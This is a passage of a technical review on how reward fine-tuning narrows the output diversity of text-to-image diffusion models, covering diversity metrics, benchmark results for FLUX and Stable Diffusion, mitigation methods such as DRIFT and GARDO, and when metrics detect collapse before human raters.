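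The Spatial Dispersion Index (SDI) measures layout diversity. An object detector draws a box around each requested object, and an algorithm pairs the boxes in one image with those in another to maximize their total overlap. The overlap of two boxes is their shared area divided by their combined area. The similarity of two images is the total overlap of the paired boxes divided by the larger of the two object counts. SDI is one minus the average similarity between images from the same prompt, so it measures diversity within a prompt rather than across prompts. Counting mistakes can also raise SDI. If two images show the same two boats in the same places but one has a third boat, their similarity is 2/3 rather than 1.

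The Photographic Variance Score (PVS) takes the average saturation $s$, average brightness $v$ and contrast $c$ of each image, and adds up their standard deviations across images:

$$\mathrm{PVS} = \mathrm{std}(s) + \mathrm{std}(v) + \mathrm{std}(c).$$

PVS needs no encoder, which makes it easy to interpret, but it doesn't account for which prompt produced which image. A model that produced black-and-white images when asked for neon colours, and neon images when asked for black and white, could still have a high PVS.

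### Results for FLUX

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1, both alone and combined with CLIP. They compared four methods: Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which are group-based; SRPO, which uses the reward's gradient; and their own D²-Align.

| Training reward and method | HPS-v2.1 | IDS (lower is more varied) | ASC | SDI | PVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX) | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
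| HPS-v2.1, DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| HPS-v2.1, Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| HPS-v2.1, SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| HPS-v2.1, D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| HPS-v2.1 + CLIP, DanceGRPO | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| HPS-v2.1 + CLIP, Flow-GRPO | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| HPS-v2.1 + CLIP, SRPO | 0.310 | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |
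| HPS-v2.1 + CLIP, D²-Align | 0.314 | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |

Training with Flow-GRPO on HPS-v2.1 as the only reward raised the HPS-v2.1 score from 0.310 to 0.367. Style coverage fell by 75%, from 0.179 to 0.044, and photographic variance fell by 59%, from 0.408 to 0.168. Faces became more alike and layouts less varied. In the example images, different portrait prompts produced nearly identical faces, and prompts that requested low-key lighting or black and white produced the same default look.

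The four scores don't always move together, so a single combined score would hide differences between them. When DanceGRPO trained on both rewards, its faces were more varied than FLUX's, but its style coverage was 40% lower.

The per-image scores for Flow-GRPO trained on HPS-v2.1 alone also moved in different directions.

| Score | FLUX | After Flow-GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 (training reward) | 0.310 | 0.367 | rose |
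| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 | rose |
| Q-Align (image quality) | 4.922 | 4.969 | rose |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.239 | almost unchanged |
| DeQA (image quality) | 4.456 | 4.432 | fell slightly |
| Aesthetic | 6.417 | 5.888 | fell |
| CLIP | 0.315 | 0.283 | fell |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 | fell |

The large falls in CLIP and GenEval show that the model had also become worse at following prompts, though a developer who checked only ImageReward and Q-Align would have thought it had improved. This run therefore supports the need for set-level measures less strongly than the PickScore run at the start, in which every held-out score rose.

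### Diversity or prompt-following?

DivGenBench prompts name the attribute they test, so a low score can mean that the model has stopped following that part of the prompt. If a prompt specifies black and white and the image is in colour, a good enough per-image score could catch the mistake without comparing images.

For Flow-GRPO, adding CLIP to the reward restored about two thirds of the lost style coverage and three fifths of the lost photographic variance, as one would expect if much of the apparent collapse came from the model ignoring keywords. However, the run with CLIP achieved only 58% of the original gain in HPS-v2.1, so some of the recovery may come from weaker optimisation of that reward.

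D²-Align also scored better than the original FLUX on all four measures. Fine-tuning on a per-image reward would not normally widen a model's range, but it can make a model better at producing the style a prompt names. D²-Align's CLIP score rose from 0.315 to 0.323, which supports this explanation.

### D²-Align

D²-Align changes the reward instead of adding a diversity term. HPS-v2.1 scores an image by the cosine similarity between its vector and the prompt's vector $e$. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy image, which brought the score closer to human judgment. They replaced such hand-picked words with a learned vector $b$:

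$$e_+ = \frac{e+b}{\|e+b\|}, \qquad e_- = \frac{e-b}{\|e-b\|}, \qquad \tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-), \qquad \omega = 1.5.$$

Without the normalisation, $\tilde e$ would be $e + 2b$. The first stage freezes the generator and adjusts $b$ for 3,000 steps to raise the corrected score of the generator's images. The second stage freezes $b$ and fine-tunes the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps.

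Chen and colleagues interpret $b$ as a correction for the reward model's bias. It may also keep outputs close to those of the base model. Because $b$ is a single vector used for every prompt and is fitted to FLUX's own images, it should point toward whatever those images have in common. The corrected reward would then favour images that resemble typical FLUX output.

The benchmark and its best-scoring method come from the same team, so an independent comparison would be valuable. Training length also differed, with 300 steps for Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO but 20 for SRPO and D²-Align's second stage. Two runs can be compared more fairly because they reached the same HPS-v2.1 score, 0.343. Of these, D²-Align trained on HPS-v2.1 did better on all four diversity scores than Flow-GRPO trained on both rewards. Raters in the team's user studies also preferred D²-Align's images.

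Chen and colleagues also used the learned vector in DanceGRPO. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and photographic variance from 0.259 to 0.437, but HPS-v2.1 fell from 0.361 to 0.319, losing about four fifths of DanceGRPO's gain. A comparison with DanceGRPO without the vector, stopped early at an HPS-v2.1 score of 0.319, would show how much of the improvement in diversity came from the vector.

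### Leaving the attribute open

*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) separates two abilities that DivGenBench doesn't distinguish. The Does-It Metric (DIM) measures variety when the prompt leaves an attribute open, as in "A table in a living room". The Can-It Metric (CIM) measures whether the model can produce an attribute on request, as in "A metal table in a living room". The benchmark covers 30 kinds of object and 494 attributes, with 930 open prompts and 14,641 specific ones.

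For each image $i$ and attribute $a$, a vision-language model estimates the probability $s(i,a)$ that the image shows, say, a metal table. The score for an attribute is its average probability minus the average for the $m-1$ alternatives of the same type:

$$S(p,a) = \overline{s(i,a)} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{a' \neq a}\overline{s(i,a')}.$$

DIM is one minus the average of $|S(p,a)|$ over the open prompts. CIM is the average of $S(p_a,a)$ over the specific prompts, where $p_a$ is a prompt that names $a$.

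Suppose the choices are wood, metal and glass, and the probability is 0.9 for the material an image shows and 0.1 for each of the others. If every table is wooden, the three values of $S$ are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, so DIM is about 0.47. If the materials are evenly mixed, DIM is 1. DIM would also be 1 if every table were so blurred that all three materials seemed equally likely, so DIM should be used with a check of image quality.

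| Model | Guidance scale | DIM (attribute left open) | CIM (attribute named) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 7.5 | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5 | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 7.5 | 0.785 | 0.326 |
| Flow-Int (Meta's internal model) | 7.5 | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Flow-Int | 5.0 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| Flow-Int | 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.261 |

FLUX produced the least variety when the prompt left an attribute unspecified, although it was better than the two smaller models at producing attributes on request. Raising Flow-Int's guidance scale had opposite effects on these two measures. A model that does well on prompts that name an attribute, like those in DivGenBench, can therefore still produce little variety when the prompt doesn't name one. For instance, all the models mostly drew wooden tables and passenger planes by default, but could draw glass tables and military planes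 when asked. Conversely, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew birds with closed wings by default but struggled to do so on request.

A model's outputs can be narrow by default even before reward fine-tuning. Teotia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between attribute scores in the training images and in the generated images for a version of Flow-Int trained on a public dataset. A low DIM is therefore a sign of narrowing from reward fine-tuning only if the base model's DIM was higher.

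DivBench applies a similar idea to people. In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) chose 20 descriptions that leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", 20 that imply a gender, such as "pope", and 20 that imply a race, such as "Maasai person". They generated 100 images for each description and used a vision-language model to label gender and race. Recall is the share of the expected groups that appear, and precision is the share of the groups shown that fit the description. For gender, a model that draws only male farmers has a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1, while a model that draws popes of both genders has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2.

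Nearly all the generators had high precision, but most, including FLUX and every version of Stable Diffusion, had low recall. Adobe Firefly had the highest recall but more often changed attributes that the description specified. Those changes would raise a general diversity score.

Neither benchmark's paper compares a model before and after reward fine-tuning. The closest evidence is the skin-tone experiment described earlier, in which training on ImageReward alone made the imbalance worse. Running DIMCIM on a base model and its fine-tuned checkpoints would be a natural next step, but the benchmark excludes people and scores only the main object, so it could miss a glossy finish or a recurring background.

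### Images from a blank prompt

Bao and colleagues generated images from a blank prompt while testing ReNFT. A blank prompt leaves every attribute open, so these images can reveal features that training adds unprompted. Reward training scores images only for real prompts, so any change in the blank-prompt images is a side effect.

Before training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produced unrelated subjects in many styles and colours. After training on PickScore, the nine images shown were mostly warm-toned, highly detailed portraits of women with similar framing. After training on GenEval, they were mostly isolated, full-length figures on plain backgrounds.

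Similar features appeared with ordinary prompts. The PickScore model tended to produce a recurring colour tone, crowded detail and single female subjects. When Bao and colleagues trained the larger FLUX.2-klein-base model on PickScore, a prompt for a pineapple character began to produce pineapple heads on human-like bodies. The template also depends on the base model. For an axolotl in the style of Minecraft, the smaller FLUX model converged on a side view and the larger one on a front view.

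The blank-prompt test is easy to run and needs no list of attributes, so it can reveal a template nobody thought to look for. It also avoids the variation that comes from prompts asking for different subjects, such as a castle or a teapot. But the evidence so far consists of small grids of images. Computing IDS on the faces, or PVS and a Vendi score on a few hundred blank-prompt images, would quantify any narrowing. A developer would still need to check ordinary prompts, because users rarely leave the prompt blank.

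### White backgrounds after training on object counts

The GenEval reward's strict object counting is a likely explanation for the plain backgrounds. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) points out that the version released with Flow-GRPO gives full marks only if the detector finds each object exactly the requested number of times. The official GenEval test accepts extra objects on some prompts. Of the base model's images, 13% passed the official test but contained extra objects, compared with under 3% after fine-tuning. For prompts with two objects, the base model's pass rate was 78% under the official rule but only 50% under the strict one. Flow-GRPO raised these rates to 99% and 95%.

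A detailed kitchen might contain a second cup, or a shape that the detector mistakes for one. A white background avoids both risks on almost any counting prompt, which would explain the white backgrounds that Bao and colleagues saw after DiffusionNFT training. *GDRO* shows that Flow-GRPO goes further and reduces GenEval images to flat, drawing-like pictures with little detail.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, saw backgrounds disappear very early in training when GenEval was the only reward, even when the requested objects were correct. Adding HPS as a second reward kept scenes richer and delayed the problem but didn't eliminate it. A KL penalty slowed training, but runs with and without it looked similar once they reached the same reward.

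Liang and colleagues think reward hacking is typically more severe with rule-based rewards than with preference rewards. Bao and colleagues argue that GenEval is less prone to it because its rules check real properties such as colour and number. Both can be true, because the objects in a GenEval-trained model's images are usually correct, but the reward doesn't depend on anything else in the scene.

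DivGenBench is poorly suited to detecting this template because one of its layout templates specifies "a clean white background". A more direct test would use prompts that don't mention a background and measure the share of nearly white pixels around image edges before and after fine-tuning.

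## Training on a diversity or distribution metric

If fine-tuning lowers a diversity measure, one remedy is to add it to the reward. The model may then overoptimize the measure, raising it in ways nobody wanted. The measure also becomes less useful as a check for overoptimization, because a high value may mean only that training raised it.

### An early attempt

In 2023, Clark and colleagues added a diversity term to the reward after dropout had failed to stop their DRaFT models from collapsing. The term rewarded differences between images in the same training batch, measured by either LPIPS or Euclidean distance. To save computation, they paired the first image with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on, instead of comparing every pair. Neither distance worked well. A large weight on the LPIPS term made the batch more varied, but it lowered the aesthetic score and led to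 overly stylised images.

The way images were paired probably contributed to the failure. With 45 animal names and an independently drawn prompt for each image, only about one pair in 45 would show the same animal, so the term did almost nothing to discourage mode collapse. LPIPS was also a poor target. A model can raise it by making pictures busier without changing a pose or composition, and a developer who tracked diversity with LPIPS would have seen an improvement.

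### A capped bonus for distance

DRIFT, the method introduced in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, compares only images made from the same prompt. For each image in a group of $G$, it computes the average squared DreamSim distance to the others,

$$d(x_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \|\mathcal{E}(x_i) - \mathcal{E}(x_j)\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder. In its simplest form, the new reward is $r(x_i) + \lambda\, d(x_i)$.

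This prevents collapse. Suppose a model draws only the digging puppy, which scores 8.3, and the running terrier, which scores 8.0. Let the distance between the two pictures be 1 and let $\lambda = 0.5$. If a share $q$ of the images are puppies, the reward is about $8.3 + 0.5(1-q)$ for a puppy and $8.0 + 0.5q$ for a terrier. Both rewards equal 8.4 at $q = 0.8$, so training settles at 80% puppies instead of 100%. The collapse lemma doesn't apply because an image's reward now depends on the other images.

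The paper also states a theorem that the bonus leaves the optimal model unchanged, but the example with the dogs shows that the optimum does change. The paper defines the bonus as the change in diversity from one denoising step to the next, a construction known as potential-based reward shaping. Over a whole denoising path, these changes add up to the diversity of the finished image. The standard result for this construction requires the diversity term to be zero at the end of the path, and here it is not. The change in the optimum is desirable, because a bonus that left it unchanged would still allow the model to collapse.

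DRIFT has two safeguards against overoptimizing the bonus. It caps the bonus, because a damaged image can be very far from every other image in its group and so earn a large bonus. If the cap is too low, most images reach it and earn the same bonus, and in the paper's tests diversity then fell quickly. DRIFT also normalizes the reward and the bonus separately before adding them, so that neither dominates just because of its scale.

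The full method also adds noise to the prompt's representation during training. It generates twice as many images as needed and trains on a group of similar ones, again chosen using DreamSim. An ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with PickScore as the reward, measures the improvement in each diversity metric.

| Components | DreamSim | CLIP | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt noise only | +9% | +15% | +5% | +3% |
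| Group selection only | +24% | +29% | +7% | +8% |
| Diversity bonus only | +50% | +29% | +49% | +22% |
| All three | +84% | +87% | +50% | +31% |

The bonus raised DreamSim diversity much more than CLIP diversity, while the other two components did the opposite. Part of the 50% gain is therefore probably specific to DreamSim. But the bonus also raised the three measures not used in training, which is good evidence that the images became more varied. Of those three, CLIP diversity is the least independent of DreamSim, because DreamSim contains CLIP.

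### Rewarding variety only in good images

GARDO, He and colleagues' method, uses the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in the group instead of the average distance, which makes it much more sensitive to duplicates. If two of eight images are identical and all other pairs are a distance of 1 apart, each duplicate still has an average distance of 0.86, but its nearest-neighbour distance is 0.

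GARDO multiplies an image's advantage, meaning its normalized reward relative to the group, by this distance $d_i$, but only if the advantage is positive:

$$A_i^{\text{shaped}} = \begin{cases} A_i\, d_i & \text{if } A_i > 0,\\ A_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Multiplying the training reward by a diversity reward keeps poor images from gaining anything by being unusual, and it avoids having to balance two rewards on different scales. But the training reward is also the measure of image quality, so a damaged image that wrongly scores highly benefits from being unusual too.

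Multiplying positive advantages by $d_i$ usually shrinks them, even for varied images, although He and colleagues describe it as amplifying the rewards of varied images. Average cosine distances between their images are around 0.2, and nearest neighbours are closer still, so almost every positive advantage shrinks, and those of near-copies fall almost to zero. A run that multiplied all positive advantages by the same small constant would separate the effect of variety from that of weaker reinforcement in general.

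They tested the bonus by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with and without it.

| Model | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward | DINOv3 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| GARDO without the bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 19.98 |
| GARDO with the bonus | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 24.95 |

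The bonus raised diversity by 25% at the same GenEval score, and all the other scores improved. If the model had raised diversity by making damaged images, those scores should have fallen. When the reward was the accuracy of rendered text, diversity rose less, from 19.89 to 21.60.

Some of these checks are weaker evidence because they use the same models as training. The diversity measure uses DINOv3, the same encoder as the bonus. GARDO also uses Aesthetic and ImageReward during training to find images with a suspiciously high training reward, and it applies its KL penalty only to those images. HPSv3 and PickScore are more independent held-out scores, and both were still slightly below the base model's.

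*Beyond the Dirac Delta* tests GARDO more independently, as a baseline for training on PickScore. GARDO's CLIP diversity was 14% higher than GRPO's on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 22% higher on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so the benefit is not limited to diversity measured with DINOv3. However, GARDO still had only about half the base models' CLIP diversity.

The result also depends on the optimiser. When He and colleagues combined GARDO with DiffusionNFT, diversity fell from the base model's 21.84 to 14.57. DiffusionNFT alone reduced it further, to 11.78. With the combination, the five per-image scores other than GenEval and text accuracy all rose above the base model's, so they did not reflect the one-third drop in diversity.

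### FID as the reward

A more ambitious approach is to replace the per-image reward with a distance between whole distributions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, did this with FID. A reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images and gives them all the same score, so it can't tell the model which images helped. Their solution is to measure the effect of replacing a few images at a time:

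1. Generate 5,000 images, balanced across the classes of ImageNet.
2. Replace 50 of them at random with new images of the same classes.
3. Compute the FID between the altered set and 5,000 real images. The reward for the 50 new images is the negative of this FID.
4. Repeat with other replacements, and normalize the rewards across the batch.
5. Train on the best quarter of the new images.
6. Regenerate the full set with the current model every ten training steps.

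*Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) uses a related reward, FIDgrad, which calculates each image's effect on FID directly. The formula shows which images such a reward favours. With a single feature, let the generated set have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and let the real images have mean $m_r$ and standard deviation $s_r$. For an image at a distance $u$ from the generated mean, the reward is

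$$r(u) = -2(m - m_r)\,u + \left(\frac{s_r}{s} - 1\right)(u^2 - s^2).$$

The first term favours images that move the generated mean towards the real one. The second favours unusual images if the generated set is too narrow and typical images if it is too wide. Suppose the means match, $s_r = 1$ and $s = 0.5$. An image at the mean gets a reward of −0.25, while an image at $u = 1$ gets 0.75. Once $s$ reaches 1, every image gets zero. A pairwise diversity bonus has no such stopping point, which is one reason DRIFT needs a cap. Neither reward distinguishes a useful unusual image from a broken one if the encoder places them close together in its feature space.

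Li and colleagues used FID to fine-tune SiT, an image generator that takes a class label instead of a text prompt. For comparison, they trained it on ImageReward, using prompts such as "an image of [class name]". The ImageReward run raised FID from 8.30 to 34.26, and its images lost variety and developed strange rainbow patterns. Training on FID gave the following results after 450 steps.

| Metric | Before | After training on FID |
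|---|---|---|
| FID | 8.30 | 5.77 |
| KID | 0.0043 | 0.0020 |
| FD-DINOv2 | 230.4 | 164.9 |
| Precision | 0.698 | 0.729 |
| Recall | 0.753 | 0.726 |
| Density | 0.767 | 0.859 |
| Coverage | 0.870 | 0.895 |

The comparison with ImageReward is uneven because it scores both runs by FID, which only one of them trained on. The rainbow patterns support the FID result in this case. It is harder to tell whether the FID run improved the images or only their FID.

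### Is a second encoder an independent check?

*AdvFD* (2026) describes a noise pattern that lowers FID from 3.31 to 2.56 when added to generated images, even though it leaves visible artifacts. The paper calls this "Fréchet hacking". It also reports that as training lowers the Fréchet distance in one feature space, the distance in another, such as CLIP's, may stop improving or get worse.

Evaluating with a second encoder can reveal exploitation of Inception's features, and in Li and colleagues' experiment it showed no sign of this. FID fell by 30% and FD-DINOv2 by 28%. An artifact that affected only Inception's features would be unlikely to lower both by nearly the same proportion. The improvement in KID is much weaker evidence against exploitation because KID also uses Inception features.

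FID and FD-DINOv2 share a formula and a set of real images, so they can have the same errors. Changing the encoder doesn't correct for an unsuitable reference set. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that the relationship between image quality and FID depends on the reference dataset, and that this remains true with DINOv2 in place of Inception and with MMD in place of the Fréchet distance.

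A lower distance is also not always desirable. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) discusses a "sign reversal", in which a change improves individual images but makes FID worse. Raising the guidance scale or using more denoising steps can have this effect. Training a model on FID therefore discourages such improvements.

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) trained image generators directly on Fréchet distances. With Inception features, a generator that needs only one denoising step reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet. But models trained with newer encoders often produced better-looking images and had worse FIDs, so selecting the model with the lowest FID would often have rejected one with better-looking images.

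In Li and colleagues' results, recall fell while coverage rose. In the earlier example with two spheres, this combination appeared when the generated images were slightly less spread out than the real ones. It could also mean that the model made fewer broken images, since a few stray images can inflate recall. Li and colleagues consider the drop in recall modest and conclude that diversity is well preserved, which is reasonable but not certain.

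Sampling bias could encourage such a contraction, because the reward uses only 5,000 images and Chen found that FID can slightly favour a narrower set when samples are small. Li and colleagues' figures suggest that this bias didn't drive the improvement. With the number of denoising steps used for evaluation, FID was 5.68 points higher on 5,000 images than on 50,000 before training, and 5.71 points higher afterwards. If the model had improved mainly by reducing the bias, this gap should have shrunk.

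Li and colleagues also trained with 50 denoising steps but evaluated with 250. With 50 denoising steps, the FID on 5,000 images was lowest at training step 250 and then rose. With 250 denoising steps, the FID on 50,000 images kept improving until training step 450. The reward was therefore getting worse under training conditions while the main evaluation was still improving. The final FID of 5.77 may be slightly optimistic because it is the lowest among the checkpoints they list.

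The largest limitation is that all of this work used ImageNet classes. ImageNet provides many real images for the model to imitate, and its labels make it easy to balance the generated set. Li and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended text prompts have no predefined labels, so building a representative set would require another method. The choice of real images would also matter more, since any mismatch between them and the intended outputs would become part of the training goal.

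### Comparing methods at the same reward

Reward–diversity frontiers help show whether a new method preserves diversity better or has only trained less. Suppose method A ends with a reward of 0.90 and a diversity of 0.40, while method B ends with a reward of 0.80 and a diversity of 0.50. These results alone can't show which method is better. If an earlier checkpoint of A had a reward of 0.80 and a diversity of 0.55, then A is more diverse than B at the same reward, and B's higher final diversity only reflects its lower reward.

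The comparison therefore needs several checkpoints from each run, unless the final rewards match. The rewards matched in GARDO's test on GenEval, where the runs with and without the bonus both scored 0.95.

Stopping training early can sacrifice much of the reward while preserving almost no extra diversity, as another of He and colleagues' experiments shows. After 400 steps of DiffusionNFT with a KL penalty, GenEval was 0.72 and diversity had fallen from 21.84 to 13.87. After 1,200 steps, GenEval had risen to 0.90 and diversity was almost unchanged at 13.70.

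*Beyond the Dirac Delta* measures DRIFT's gain in diversity over a baseline at equal reward, and its gain in reward at equal diversity. Since checkpoints rarely match exactly, it selects a DRIFT checkpoint that slightly exceeds the baseline on the matched quantity, which makes the comparison conservative. But it uses DreamSim to match diversity, and DRIFT trains on DreamSim. Two models with equal DreamSim diversity could differ on other diversity measures. Matching the models on DINOv3 diversity and plotting a held-out preference score would be a stronger test.

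According to the abstract, DRIFT's average gains are 4% to 81% in diversity at matched reward and 14% to 56% in reward at matched diversity. The same averages appear in the main results table, which has a single row for DRIFT in each experiment. That row may therefore combine two checkpoints, in which case there may be no single model with both the diversity and the PickScore listed.

A good comparison should include the simplest ways of weakening fine-tuning. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2, used PickScore as a held-out score, and compared early stopping, a KL penalty and scaling down the LoRA weights. LoRA scaling gave the best results, and a developer can trace a whole curve from one fine-tuned model by varying the scale. Neither the DRIFT paper nor the GARDO paper includes this curve, and both methods would be more convincing if they beat it.

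Faster training is a separate advantage. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) redesigned several fine-tuning methods, partly by using more computation on selected denoising steps. In one case study, the redesigned method raised the aesthetic score faster than the original, with about the same tradeoff between reward and KL divergence. Another redesign scored 0.97 on GenEval with an estimated fifth of the training compute, but Lee and colleagues took the original method's results from a published graph, so they couldn't compare KL. They caution that their changes don't eliminate reward hacking. KL can rise from a change in style alone, so their curves don't measure how much diversity each method lost.

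## Whether the metrics move before human raters notice

A diversity metric is most useful as a warning if it changes early enough for a developer to stop a run before people start to dislike the images. The existing evidence about this lead time is indirect. Whether the metric changes first also depends on what the raters see and what they have to judge.

### Defining the alarm and the human onset

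Any metric varies by chance, so an alarm needs a threshold. As with the noise floor for recall, one can find the normal range by scoring several fresh batches of base-model images. If these scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the alarm goes off at the first checkpoint whose score lies outside $m \pm 3s$.

A band narrower than $m \pm 3s$ would cause too many false alarms because a run has many checkpoints. If the noise is normally distributed, an unchanged model has a 4.6% chance of falling outside $m \pm 2s$ at each check. Over 30 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 75%. With $m \pm 3s$, it is 8%.

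The human onset is the first checkpoint that raters reliably like less than an earlier checkpoint. Comparing each checkpoint only with the base model would put the onset too late, because images usually improve before they get worse. In the saturation example, people whose ideal saturation was 2 liked the model best at a KL of 2, but they still preferred it to the base model until the KL reached 8.

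How soon a study can reliably detect that raters prefer an earlier checkpoint depends on how many votes it collects. For an 80% chance of detecting a preference at the 5% significance level, it needs about 780 votes if the true split is 55 to 45, 200 if it is 60 to 40, and 50 if it is 70 to 30.

The lead time runs from the metric's alarm to the human onset, when raters first notice that the images have degraded. It depends partly on sample size, because generating more images per checkpoint reduces the metric's noise and triggers the alarm earlier, while hiring more raters moves the human onset earlier. A positive lead time doesn't prove much by itself. A rule that triggers the alarm at step 50 of every run has a positive lead time whenever the images get worse after step 50. To be useful, a metric must also stay within its normal range in runs that raters never find degraded, or at least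 change much later in those runs.

Training steps are also a poor unit for comparing runs. Liang and colleagues found that a KL penalty mainly changes how fast reward hacking develops, so a metric that moves 200 steps before human raters notice a problem in one run could move 600 steps before they notice it in a slower one. Reporting how much the reward rose over that interval would make runs easier to compare.

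### One image or a grid

Many human evaluations show raters one image from each model. Let $w(x, y)$ be the probability that a rater prefers image $x$ to image $y$. For a given prompt, model $p$'s expected share of the votes against model $q$ is

$$W(p, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p,\; y \sim q}\,[\,w(x, y)\,].$$

The share of the votes is an average over individual images, like a mean reward. Suppose a collapsed model picks one image at random from $p$ for each prompt and returns it for every seed. Averaged over that random choice, its share of the votes is the same as $p$'s. Raters who see only single images therefore can't detect this kind of mode collapse, however many raters there are. They may still notice style narrowing, since someone who judges fifty prompts in a row could see that the same face keeps appearing.

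A grid of images from different seeds makes mode collapse visible, but a small grid can miss its early stages. The table assumes that some share of seeds produce the same picture and each of the others produces a unique one. It shows how often a grid contains the repeated picture at least twice.

| Share of seeds giving the repeated picture | Grid of 4 | Grid of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 23% |
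| 20% | 18% | 56% |
| 50% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 97% | almost 100% |

The choice of display can therefore change the lead time considerably, as the invented run below shows. The base model's diversity score normally stays between 0.235 and 0.245. Each percentage is the share of 200 votes for the best earlier checkpoint, so a reliable preference requires about 57%.

| Training step | Diversity | Prefer the earlier checkpoint, one image | Prefer the earlier checkpoint, grid |
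|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.238 | 38% | 40% |
| 200 | 0.225 | 35% | 42% |
| 300 | 0.190 | 40% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.160 | 44% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.130 | 48% | 74% |
| 600 | 0.110 | 61% | 82% |

The alarm goes off at step 200. Raters who see grids object at step 400, a lead time of 200 steps. Raters who see single images don't object until step 600, a lead time of 400 steps, and they object because the individual images have become worse.

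When raters appear to notice a loss of variety also depends on the question they are asked. A rater may see that a row of images is repetitive and still find it more attractive. Asking which row is more varied would then detect the loss earlier than asking which row the rater prefers. Albuquerque and colleagues found that people judged variety no better than chance unless they knew which attribute to look for, so a vague question could delay detection.

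### The missing time course

A search found no study in which people rated successive checkpoints of one training run while the researchers also tracked diversity, though one may exist.

Researchers often inspect checkpoints by eye. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) stopped training on an aesthetic reward after the seventh epoch because further optimisation could weaken the match between images and prompts. It also compared images from successive training iterations and judged that ReFL had overoptimised by iteration 14. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) shows images for DDPO and DRaFT from "the last checkpoint before significant collapse". These choices are informal estimates of when people notice overoptimisation. But the researchers knew which method had made each image, and they didn't check whether a diversity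 metric would have signalled the problem earlier or later.

Sorokin and colleagues come closer to reporting a time course. During a ReFL run on Stable Diffusion 1.5, within-prompt diversity, FID and the logarithmic spectral distance all worsened while HPSv2.1 rose. Over the same period, the paper's example images became more appealing, although faces grew more alike and similar spots of light appeared in the backgrounds. The metrics seem to have worsened before a person would notice a problem in single images, but HPSv2.1 was the training reward, and the researchers themselves judged the images' appeal.

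### Held-out scores in place of raters

Every held-out score rose in Liu and colleagues' PickScore run without a KL penalty and in Bao and colleagues' DiffusionNFT run on PickScore, although both models lost much of their diversity. If held-out scores agreed with raters who see one image at a time, a diversity metric would have revealed a problem in both runs before those raters objected.

Diversity can also fall well before most of the reward gain arrives. This happened in a DiffusionNFT run with a KL penalty by He et al., where monitoring diversity would probably have triggered a warning early. However, GenEval was the training reward, so the run doesn't show when human raters would have started to object.

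Held-out scores are an imperfect substitute for human raters. Jena and colleagues note that most reward models trained on large preference datasets reach at most 65–70% validation accuracy. The scores can also share the training reward's biases, such as a tolerance for artifacts, and keep rising after people start to dislike the images. Lead times based on held-out scores are therefore probably overestimates.

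The same problem affects the "gold score" in *GRPO-Guard* (2026), which modifies Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO to reduce overoptimization. The gold score combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward to estimate image quality. *GRPO-Guard* also tracks quality with PickScore when training on GenEval or text rendering. All of these scores judge one image at a time, so their curves can show when individual images get worse but not whether diversity fell first.

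*GRPO-Guard* also includes a human evaluation, in which evaluators compared 100 pairs of images on GenEval and text rendering. They clearly favoured GRPO-Guard over the baseline methods for image quality and overall quality. This supports the view that the baselines had damaged their images by the end of training. It doesn't show when the damage became visible, and the evaluators didn't assess diversity.

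Runs with and without a KL penalty are hard to compare because the penalty also slows training. In the text-rendering experiment, *GRPO-Guard* found that a KL coefficient of 0.04 made Flow-GRPO much less efficient. If images deteriorate later with the penalty, this may only be because the reward also rises later.

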